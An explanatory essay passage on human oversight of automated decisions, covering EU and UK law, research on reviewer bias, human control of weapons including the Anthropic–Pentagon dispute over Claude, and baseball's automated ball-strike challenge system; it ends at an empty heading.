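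The law sensibly mentions automation bias, but it requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias, not that they catch a minimum share of errors. A bank could show its staff a training video and never find out whether they notice wrong scores. Measuring the share of wrong scores they catch would give the bank much better evidence than a training record. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains how to comply or who the overseer should be, and that the person who is supposed to override a system is penalised for doing so.

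The rules also group together very different kinds of involvement. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three of them:

- **Trivial monitoring.** The person can only let the system finish or stop it. A driver can take the route that a navigation app suggests or ignore it.
- **Endpoint action.** The person completes the decision, for example by choosing between the fastest route and the one that uses least fuel.
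- **Involved interaction.** The person and the system exchange information repeatedly. The app asks why the driver is travelling and when they need to arrive, and may end up suggesting the train.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because the person has more influence and more chances to spot a problem. However, it also makes it harder to establish afterwards whether the person or the system was responsible for the result. They want the law to recognise these differences when it assigns responsibility, partly to avoid making scapegoats of people who could do little more than press "stop".

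Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick people out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker would wrongly confirm one in five false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in 25. The real benefit will probably be smaller, because the software's false matches tend to involve people who look alike, so both checkers may well make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

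None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Until December 2027, someone whose bank refuses them a loan can rely on Article 22 but not on Article 14.

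### The United Kingdom's different approach

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. British organisations may now generally automate significant decisions without relying on one of the old article's three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

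The British law is clearer than the GDPR that adding a token reviewer does not change how the law treats a decision, because it defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". However, classifying a decision as solely automated now has milder legal consequences, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | UK law of 2025 |
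|---|---|---|---|
| **What it regulates** | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | High-risk AI systems | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| **Starting point** | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed, with human oversight | Allowed, with safeguards, unless sensitive data are used |
| **What the person is for** | To take part in the decision, or to review it on request | To prevent or minimise harm | To review the decision on request |

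In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) after a year-long inquiry. It concluded that existing law is "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

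The committee's standard of independence is demanding, and in the heart-sound trial, judging before seeing the AI's answer was not enough to meet it. An organisation that wants to meet it would need to check what its reviewers decide, as well as when they see the AI's answer.

The committee also found that people often don't know when AI affects them. It wants organisations to say when they use AI that significantly affects people, and to explain what they use it for, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The government has not yet answered. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) noted on 1 December that the response had been due by 14 November.

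### Reasons, contestation and dignity

Some arguments for human review do not depend on whether the reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the machine. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. Legal scholars have also argued that people are owed reasons, a chance to contest decisions and respect for their dignity. A hypothetical loan officer who reviews 1,000 refusals recommended by an AI and changes only five can illustrate what these arguments require in practice.

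One argument for human review is that a person whose loan application fails should be able to find out why. They can then correct a mistake, improve their chances next time or object that the reason is unfair. The officer reviewing the AI's decisions can provide this explanation even if they agree with every refusal, but only if they know what actually led to each one. If the AI marked an applicant down for moving house four times in three years and the officer tells them that their income was too low, the applicant still doesn't know why they were refused.

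Software can also write explanations. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) warns that general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, produces fluent justifications that may only look like explanations. An officer who simply forwards such a text to the applicant adds nothing to it. The argument from reasons therefore mainly supports accurate explanations, whether a person or software writes them. A person becomes more important when the applicant asks whether frequent moves should count against someone who had to follow a job, because somebody at the bank has to defend that policy or change it.

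Applicants may contest a decision because they know something the AI does not. For example, a missed payment may belong to someone with the same name, or date from a month in hospital. The officer's low rate of disagreement with the AI is weak evidence of whether applicants can contest decisions effectively, because most have no new information and many refusals are correct. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants object and five of them show that the bank used wrong data. An officer who corrects those five decisions has done the job well and still agrees with 99.5% of the AI's recommendations. If the officer instead tells all 50 that their score is still too low, they have not had a real chance to contest the decision.

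This argument doesn't require a human to be in the loop from the start. A bank could let the AI refuse applications by itself and have officers deal only with objections. That is acceptable if people can wait for a correction, but not if the first decision does immediate harm, as it did when Michigan's unemployment agency took money from people's wages. People also need to know what has happened to them before they can contest it, as Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, emphasised in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

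**Dignity.** SCHUFA's method assigns a person to a group and predicts that they will behave like its other members. Some people find it disrespectful for a machine to make an important decision this way, even if its prediction is right. An officer who reads the whole application considers the applicant as an individual, even if the officer then agrees with the AI. If the officer just clicks "confirm" after five seconds, the bank has arguably treated the applicant worse than if it had openly used a machine, because it has also misled them.

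The argument from dignity is the hardest to apply. Nobody can tell from the decisions alone how seriously the officer considered each person, and human decisions are not always respectful. Many customers would probably prefer an instant, correct answer about a €200 overdraft to waiting until next week for a person to consider their case. The argument is much stronger when a decision could separate a family or send someone to prison, because the person affected has more reason to want to be heard by someone who understands what is at stake.

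All three arguments therefore require the officer to pay attention, but not to disagree with the system often. Contestation is the most useful of the three in law because regulators can check it. They can count how many people objected, read a sample of the objections and see whether the officer dealt with what each person said.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies on human oversight and considers most of them misguided. Green divides them into three types. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, and a third type requires officials' input to be meaningful.

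Green argues first that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, which agrees with much of the evidence on automation bias and on combinations of people and AI. Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems seem legitimate. Suppose a city wants to use an algorithm that predicts which parents will neglect their children, and critics object that it mostly detects poverty. The city can reply that a social worker makes every final decision. The algorithm stays in use although nobody has answered the objection, and after a mistake both the city and the software company can blame the social worker.

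Green proposes to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way to regulate government algorithms. It has two stages:

1. The agency has to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it proposes human oversight as a safeguard, it has to show evidence that people can actually provide it.
2. The public or its representatives review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if they approve.

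Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency. At present, an agency can appoint a reviewer and leave critics to prove that the reviewer makes no difference. Under the proposal, it would have to test its social workers on past cases, including some where the algorithm was wrong, before using the system on any family.

The proposal has drawbacks. A government may use hundreds of algorithms, and reviewing them carefully would take years unless reviewers concentrated on the most serious ones. Democratic approval also doesn't protect unpopular groups well, since voters may support a harsh system for detecting benefit fraud. The proposal is also designed for public agencies. SCHUFA and the banks that buy its scores do not answer to voters, so a regulator would have to review their evidence instead.

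### An experiment on whether overseers stop discrimination

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested one of the main hopes behind the EU rules. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

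The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which measured how productive they would be as employees. They also received a small sum to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender, which measured how well they would repay a loan. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict the results. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

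Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's recommendations and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| | Effect on men and women | Effect on Germans and Italians |
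|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | Professionals favoured women | Professionals favoured Germans |
| **Fair AI** | Gender discrimination disappeared | Nationality bias remained |
| **Generic AI** | Professionals favoured men | Professionals favoured Germans |

Human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination against women. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, so the warning did not make them selective. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

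Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following the AI every time. They often went against it to choose applicants they already preferred, and both Germans and Italians said they preferred applicants from their own country.

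These professionals disagreed with the AI very often, yet its bias affected whom they chose. This is a problem for any regulator who wants to judge reviewers by how often they disagree with the machine. The regulator would need to check whether reviewers reject the unfair recommendations in particular.

Follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why they did not. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, many had the power to prevent discrimination but lacked a fitting intention to do so.

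The experiment is a better test of how people use advice than of how trained overseers behave. Nobody had asked the professionals to prevent discrimination, and they were paid for picking the most productive or trustworthy applicant. They saw a short table of characteristics, while a real recruiter could read a CV or phone a former employer. Results can also differ in other settings, as at Jobindex, where recruiters and AI together treated men and women more equally.

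Correcting the AI in advance did more for equality between men and women than relying on people to resist it. This supports Green's view that an institution should examine the system before anyone uses it. The fair AI was less accurate than the generic one, at about 85% compared with about 92%, although the researchers did not test either on separate data. The correction also did not address the professionals' preference for Germans, so an institution would have to monitor its staff's choices as well as its software.

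### What defenders of human review can reply

One reply is that experiments and statistics miss the cases where people are most useful. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A loan officer can ask a restaurant owner why last year's income fell and learn that the street outside was closed for roadworks. This is a good reason to send ambiguous applications to people, but not to have people confirm the automated decisions on the rest.

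Organisations can also choose their reviewers better. Two executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, accept that human review may only replace the machine's bias with a person's. They recommend deciding what the review is for before choosing who does it. A bank worried about accuracy needs someone who understands lending, while one worried about fairness also has to define what it means by fair and measure the results. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend that somebody check reviewers' overrides for signs of prejudice.

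General-purpose AI makes such checks harder. A credit score can be compared with what the borrower later did, but there may be no agreed standard for a good summary of a witness statement. Relins and Birks argue that human review of these outputs rests on assumptions that no longer hold, and they want British police forces to pause operational use until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. Like Green, they would require evidence before deployment instead of trusting a reviewer to make up for its absence.

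The best reply to Green is that the right to contest a decision relies less on the reviewer's vigilance, because the applicant points out which decision may be wrong, and often why. Suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 refusals are mistaken, and its officers, like the insurer's handlers, catch half of the errors they review but wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions. Reviewing every refusal would then introduce more mistakes than it corrected. If only 50 applicants objected, ten of whom had been wrongly refused, the officers would correct about five mistakes and introduce about one. They would probably do even better, since an applicant can bring a payslip or a doctor's letter that the AI never saw.

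But the other ten wrongly refused applicants would get no help, because they did not object. Some may not have known that software was involved, and others may have lacked the time or confidence to argue with the bank. The disclosure duty that the British committee recommends would help those who did not know. To help the others, the bank would have to look for errors itself, for example by having officers reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the AI's recommendation.

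## Human control of weapons

Human control of a weapon has to come before or during its use, because nobody can undo a mistaken attack that has killed people. A wrongly refused loan, by contrast, can be corrected after the applicant objects. The case for human control rests on performance, since a person might prevent a mistaken attack, and on accountability, since somebody should answer for the deaths. The EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems, so the limits on AI weapons come from the law of war, national policies and promises between governments.

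### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which revised a 2012 directive. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A person can exercise judgment over the use of a weapon without being in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Suppose a commander learns that an enemy air-defence unit is hiding in an empty stretch of desert. The commander launches a drone that searches the area for two hours and attacks any radar that matches the enemy's. Nobody approves the target, but the commander has exercised judgment by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. Launching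 the same drone near a civilian airport with a similar radar would be poor judgment and could break the law of war.

The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles are exempt from this approval.

The vague wording is useful because a ship with 20 seconds to stop a missile needs a different arrangement from a drone that searches for vehicles in a town. But the vagueness also makes it hard for an outsider to show that the department has broken its own rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not clearing up the ambiguities of the 2012 text. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not bind the police or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

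The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the department can change it. The department must tell Congress within 30 days of any change and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

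In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance followed two months later. Some members of Congress want firmer limits. MeriTalk describes a bill by Elissa Slotkin that would forbid drones from killing people without explicit human authorisation, and one by Adam Schiff that would give a named commander final authority over any use of force involving AI weapons. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

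### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either joint statement.

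These are political promises, and no inspections verify them. Slotkin's bill would write part of the American promise into law by forbidding the Pentagon to use AI to authorise a nuclear launch.

The Lima statement also covers less than the earlier American one, because it mentions the decision but not the information used to make it. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI's warning of an attack still makes the decision, but human control may make little difference if the warning is wrong and nobody can check it in that time.

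### Petrov and the Patriot batteries

The best-known case of a person rejecting such a warning happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

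Petrov's job was to assess the system's warning for the leaders who could launch a strike. He could not launch one himself. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system.

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify, track and shoot down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft:

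- **A British Tornado, 23 March.** The system classified the returning jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The crew fired, and both airmen died. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide.
- **An American F/A-18, 2 April.** The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The pilot died.

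A human was in the loop for the first shot and, at best, on the loop for the second. Both aircraft were lost, so the crew's formal role explains little. Petrov's situation differed from theirs in more important ways.

Petrov had more time to think than the Tornado crew. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia, so he had several minutes, and his superiors would still have had some time after that. The Tornado crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

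**Independent information.** Petrov compared the warning with what he knew about nuclear strategy, which did not depend on the satellites. Ground radars could also confirm or refute the warning once any missiles came over the horizon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond the system's own classification of the aircraft. The Tornado's identification signal did not reach them, and their battery lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider picture of aircraft in the area.

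**Freedom to refuse.** The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Petrov was also under pressure to follow procedure, and another officer might have confirmed the attack. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers taught to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education.

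Petrov's case is good evidence that a person can catch an error that a machine cannot, but one success does not show how often people catch such errors. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. A country whose safety depends on which officer is on duty needs a better warning system as well as a thoughtful officer.

The Patriot cases also show how rare errors accumulate. A US Defense Science Board task force noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even a tiny error rate could therefore kill someone. The task force recommended better identification and more operator control. The Tornado shootdown suggests that identification matters more, because an operator who sees only the system's wrong identification can make the same mistake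 manually.

### The responsibility gap

Even if an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, some philosophers would object that nobody could fairly answer for the mistakes that remained. Andreas Matthias described this problem for learning machines in general in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
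2. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that its makers and users could not have predicted.
3. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither its makers nor its users have the necessary knowledge and control.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons and added the moral premise that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly take responsibility for the deaths. He considered the programmers, the commander and the machine, and rejected each. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose the target, and the programmers may have warned the army that the weapon was unpredictable. The machine did choose the target, but punishing it makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

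People can be held responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot predict the particular accident. Suppose a commander sends 100 drones to destroy tanks in a town, and tests have shown that one attack in 200 hits a civilian vehicle instead. If each drone makes one attack, there is about a 39% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle. Nobody can predict which vehicle a drone will hit, but the commander knows the risk and decides whether to take it. If the manufacturer concealed the test results, it should be held responsible for the deaths. If nobody tested the drones properly, the officials who approved them should be held responsible.

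Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He thought that holding commanders responsible becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous. But commanders choose whether to release a weapon, and releasing one they know is unpredictable is more reckless than releasing a reliable one. The reply therefore defeats premise 3 in most realistic cases, especially if the army stops the software from learning after testing.

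Even if everyone takes proper care, the drone may still hit the bus. The same can happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions, so if Sparrow's premise means that every accident must have a culprit, it would rule out many accepted weapons. There is also a legal difficulty, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a careless commander or manufacturer may have neither. Governments could close much of this gap by deciding in advance who must investigate, pay compensation and face punishment for negligence. Appointing an operator who has three seconds to veto each attack would only create a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator is blamed for strikes they had little chance to prevent.

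### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments ask for "meaningful human control" of weapons, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. If the commander's reason for an attack is to destroy tanks while sparing civilians, the drone must hold back when a bus drives between them.
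- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. The desert drone could meet both if it reliably recognised enemy radars and the commander understood its limits. The Patriot crew approved the shot that brought down the Tornado, but their system failed the tracking condition because it reacted to a flight path without distinguishing a friendly jet from a missile. Tracing was also weak because the army had not taught the crew enough about false alarms.

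This is a more useful standard than asking whether someone pressed a button. Its weakness is that tracking comes in degrees. No weapon responds to every relevant fact, and the theory sets no limit on how often one may fail to do so. It also leaves open whose reasons should prevail if the developer and the army disagree.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The members did not decide whether the agreement should be binding. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulating the rest.

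No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The UN group discussing these weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks. But its resolutions do not bind governments, and a treaty would bind only those that joined it.

The wording of a treaty matters as well as the votes. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the US position in these talks, according to CNAS (2023), an American security think tank. A treaty with that wording would permit the desert drone, but one that required a person to select every target would prohibit it, along with some missile defences that people already rely on.

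### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic disputed who sets the limits on the use of Anthropic's AI model Claude. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

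The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute developed. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

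Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted. He also argued that these weapons needed proper oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

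The department's main argument was about authority. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports this position, arguing on democratic grounds that officials accountable to the public should decide how to fight a war, and that a company should not build itself into military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. A commander who relied on Claude in planning would have reason to worry if Anthropic might object halfway through a campaign. The department also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

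The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes a Pentagon memo that describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI.

The immediate practical stakes were smaller than this suggests, and the two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide on such uses in future. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the department was not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within autonomous weapons. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

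A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would also have given Anthropic little assurance about that future. The department can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and as of April Congress had passed no law on how reliable a military AI model must be. If the department relaxed its policy, the contract would therefore have allowed more uses, within the limits of the law of war.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws, with opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The court noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. It also said that the department was free to choose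 another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Department of War's view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law, which allowed the department to exclude Claude from its supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

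By September, with the litigation still under way, the department was about to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Whether Anthropic objected on reliability or principle

At the time, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei did not call them wrong in themselves, and he offered to help improve them. In a January email to the department, he based the proposed limits on how Anthropic's models behaved, including how they failed. By contrast, he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would still apply even if the models were more accurate.

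Anthropic's position still rested partly on principle. The company told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". In an essay that January, Amodei had also called for firm limits on AI abuses by democracies, while discussing both autonomous weapons and surveillance. These statements suggest that the company objected on principle to supplying technology it considered unsafe, an objection that would not rule out supplying it once it was safe.

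The demand for guardrails is harder to classify. If a future Claude attacked the wrong target once in 10,000 decisions, and trained soldiers did so once in 1,000, the objection about reliability would no longer apply. Requiring a soldier to approve each attack might then make the results worse. Amodei's statement implies that Anthropic would still want proper oversight, but he does not specify what kind, or what error rate would be low enough.

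That omission weakened Anthropic's position, because a supplier that objects on grounds of reliability should be able to say what evidence would change its mind. The department also weakened its position by not offering to let Anthropic's limit expire once Claude had passed an agreed test, even though its own directive requires realistic testing before anyone uses an autonomous weapon. Such a test would have let both sides find out whether they disagreed about Claude's reliability, though it would not have settled who has the final say.

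## Human umpires and automatic ball-strike calls in baseball

A camera system can now call balls and strikes more accurately than a human umpire. Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, still has umpires make these calls and consults the cameras only when a player appeals. It adopted this arrangement for the 2026 season after trying full automation in its minor leagues and rejecting it. Accuracy cannot explain that choice, and a wrong call rarely does the kind of harm that somebody has to answer for, so tradition is left as the main reason. Baseball keeps such thorough records that the accuracy lost to this tradition can be estimated.

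### Balls, strikes and the cameras

A pitcher throws the ball towards a batter, who stands beside a flat slab called home plate. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire behind the catcher decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above the plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike; otherwise, it is called a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, while four balls let the batter walk to first base. When a batter has three balls and two strikes, the umpire's next call decides between these outcomes.

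The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) measures whether a pitch crosses the strike zone, which the umpire judges by eye. MLB (2025) explains that 12 cameras around the field track the pitch and software compares its position with a flat rectangle as wide as the plate, which is 17 inches (43 cm). The bottom of the rectangle is at 27% of the batter's height and the top at 53.5%, so for a batter 183 cm tall, the zone runs from about 49 cm to 98 cm above the ground. If any part of the ball touches the rectangle, the pitch is a strike.

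MLB had to define a strike before a machine could call one. The traditional zone was a three-dimensional space whose height depended on the batter's stance, and each umpire interpreted it a little differently. Associated Press' *Robot umpires approved for MLB in 2026 as part of challenge system* (2025) reports that the league tried three-dimensional versions before settling on a rectangle at the middle of the plate. A curving pitch that crosses only the front corner of the plate can now be a ball. The league also lowered the automated zone after players found it taller than they expected, according to Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025). The machine is "more accurate" in that it applies this new definition more consistently than a person can.

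### Two ways to use the machine

MLB tested two formats in its minor leagues. Under full automation, the system called every pitch and sent the result to the umpire's earpiece. The umpire announced it, and made the call himself only if the system failed. In the challenge format, the umpire calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher may appeal by immediately tapping their cap or helmet. Nobody else may help them decide. About 15 seconds later, the scoreboard shows where the ball went, and the system's call is final.

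Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. After two failed challenges, a team cannot contest another call unless the game goes into extra innings.

In the challenge format, the automatic system checks the umpire's call, and no person can overrule the system. Human review usually works the other way around, as when an insurer's claims handler checks an AI's recommendation.

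Triple-A, the level just below the major leagues, began the 2023 season with full automation in half of its games and challenges in the other half. It switched entirely to challenges in June 2024, so players and staff had experienced both formats. Rick Sweet, a veteran Triple-A manager, tells Eggers (2026), in *The ABC’s of ABS*, that full automation, with calls relayed to the umpire by earpiece, was "terrible", but that he has come to like the challenge system.

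### Why MLB chose appeals

In an internal MLB poll of Triple-A players and field staff, 54% preferred the challenge format, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% preferred full automation. In total, 62% wanted the machine to have some role, but 92% wanted a person to make the first call. Commissioner Rob Manfred said the players' strong preference was a key factor in the decision.

In a survey of fans at exhibition games in spring 2025, 72% said ABS had improved their experience, and 69% preferred a challenge system over human umpires alone. The results that MLB published do not include full automation as an option, so they cannot show whether fans rejected it.

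A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire approved the challenge system in September 2025. Adams (2025), in *MLB Competition Committee Approves Automated Ball-Strike System For 2026 Season*, reports a vote of 9 to 2, with one player and the umpire against. The owners had enough votes to win without any players, so MLB probably had another reason to consider what players wanted, which is that players who resent a rule can make a league hard to run.

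Players wanted to keep pitch framing, a catcher's skill of receiving a pitch just outside the zone with such a still body and subtle movement of the glove that the umpire calls it a strike. Jeff Mathis and Austin Hedges made careers out of it (MLB Trade Rumors, 2025), though the former manager Bobby Valentine considers it cheating. Framing works by causing errors, so anyone who wants to preserve it has to want some of the errors too. Full automation would make framing worthless, whereas under the challenge format a catcher can still fool the umpire and hope that the batter doesn't appeal.

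Catchers whose value depends on framing also have a career interest in keeping human ball-strike calls, much like the drivers who want a person aboard self-driving taxis. The umpires' jobs were less at risk, because even under full automation somebody had to stand behind the plate to announce the calls and judge the other plays there.

Manfred thinks umpires were "more receptive" to full automation than to the challenge system. Dodger Blue's *Rob Manfred* quotes him explaining to *The New York Times* that if the machine calls every pitch, nobody knows what the umpire would have called, but a successful challenge shows a whole stadium that he was wrong. This is Manfred's impression, not a poll of umpires. Their representative voted against the challenge system, but that vote doesn't show which alternative he preferred. Still, the reaction is plausible, since Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors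 Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) relays a report that some umpires felt the league was holding them to a nearly impossible standard.

### What the compromise costs in accuracy

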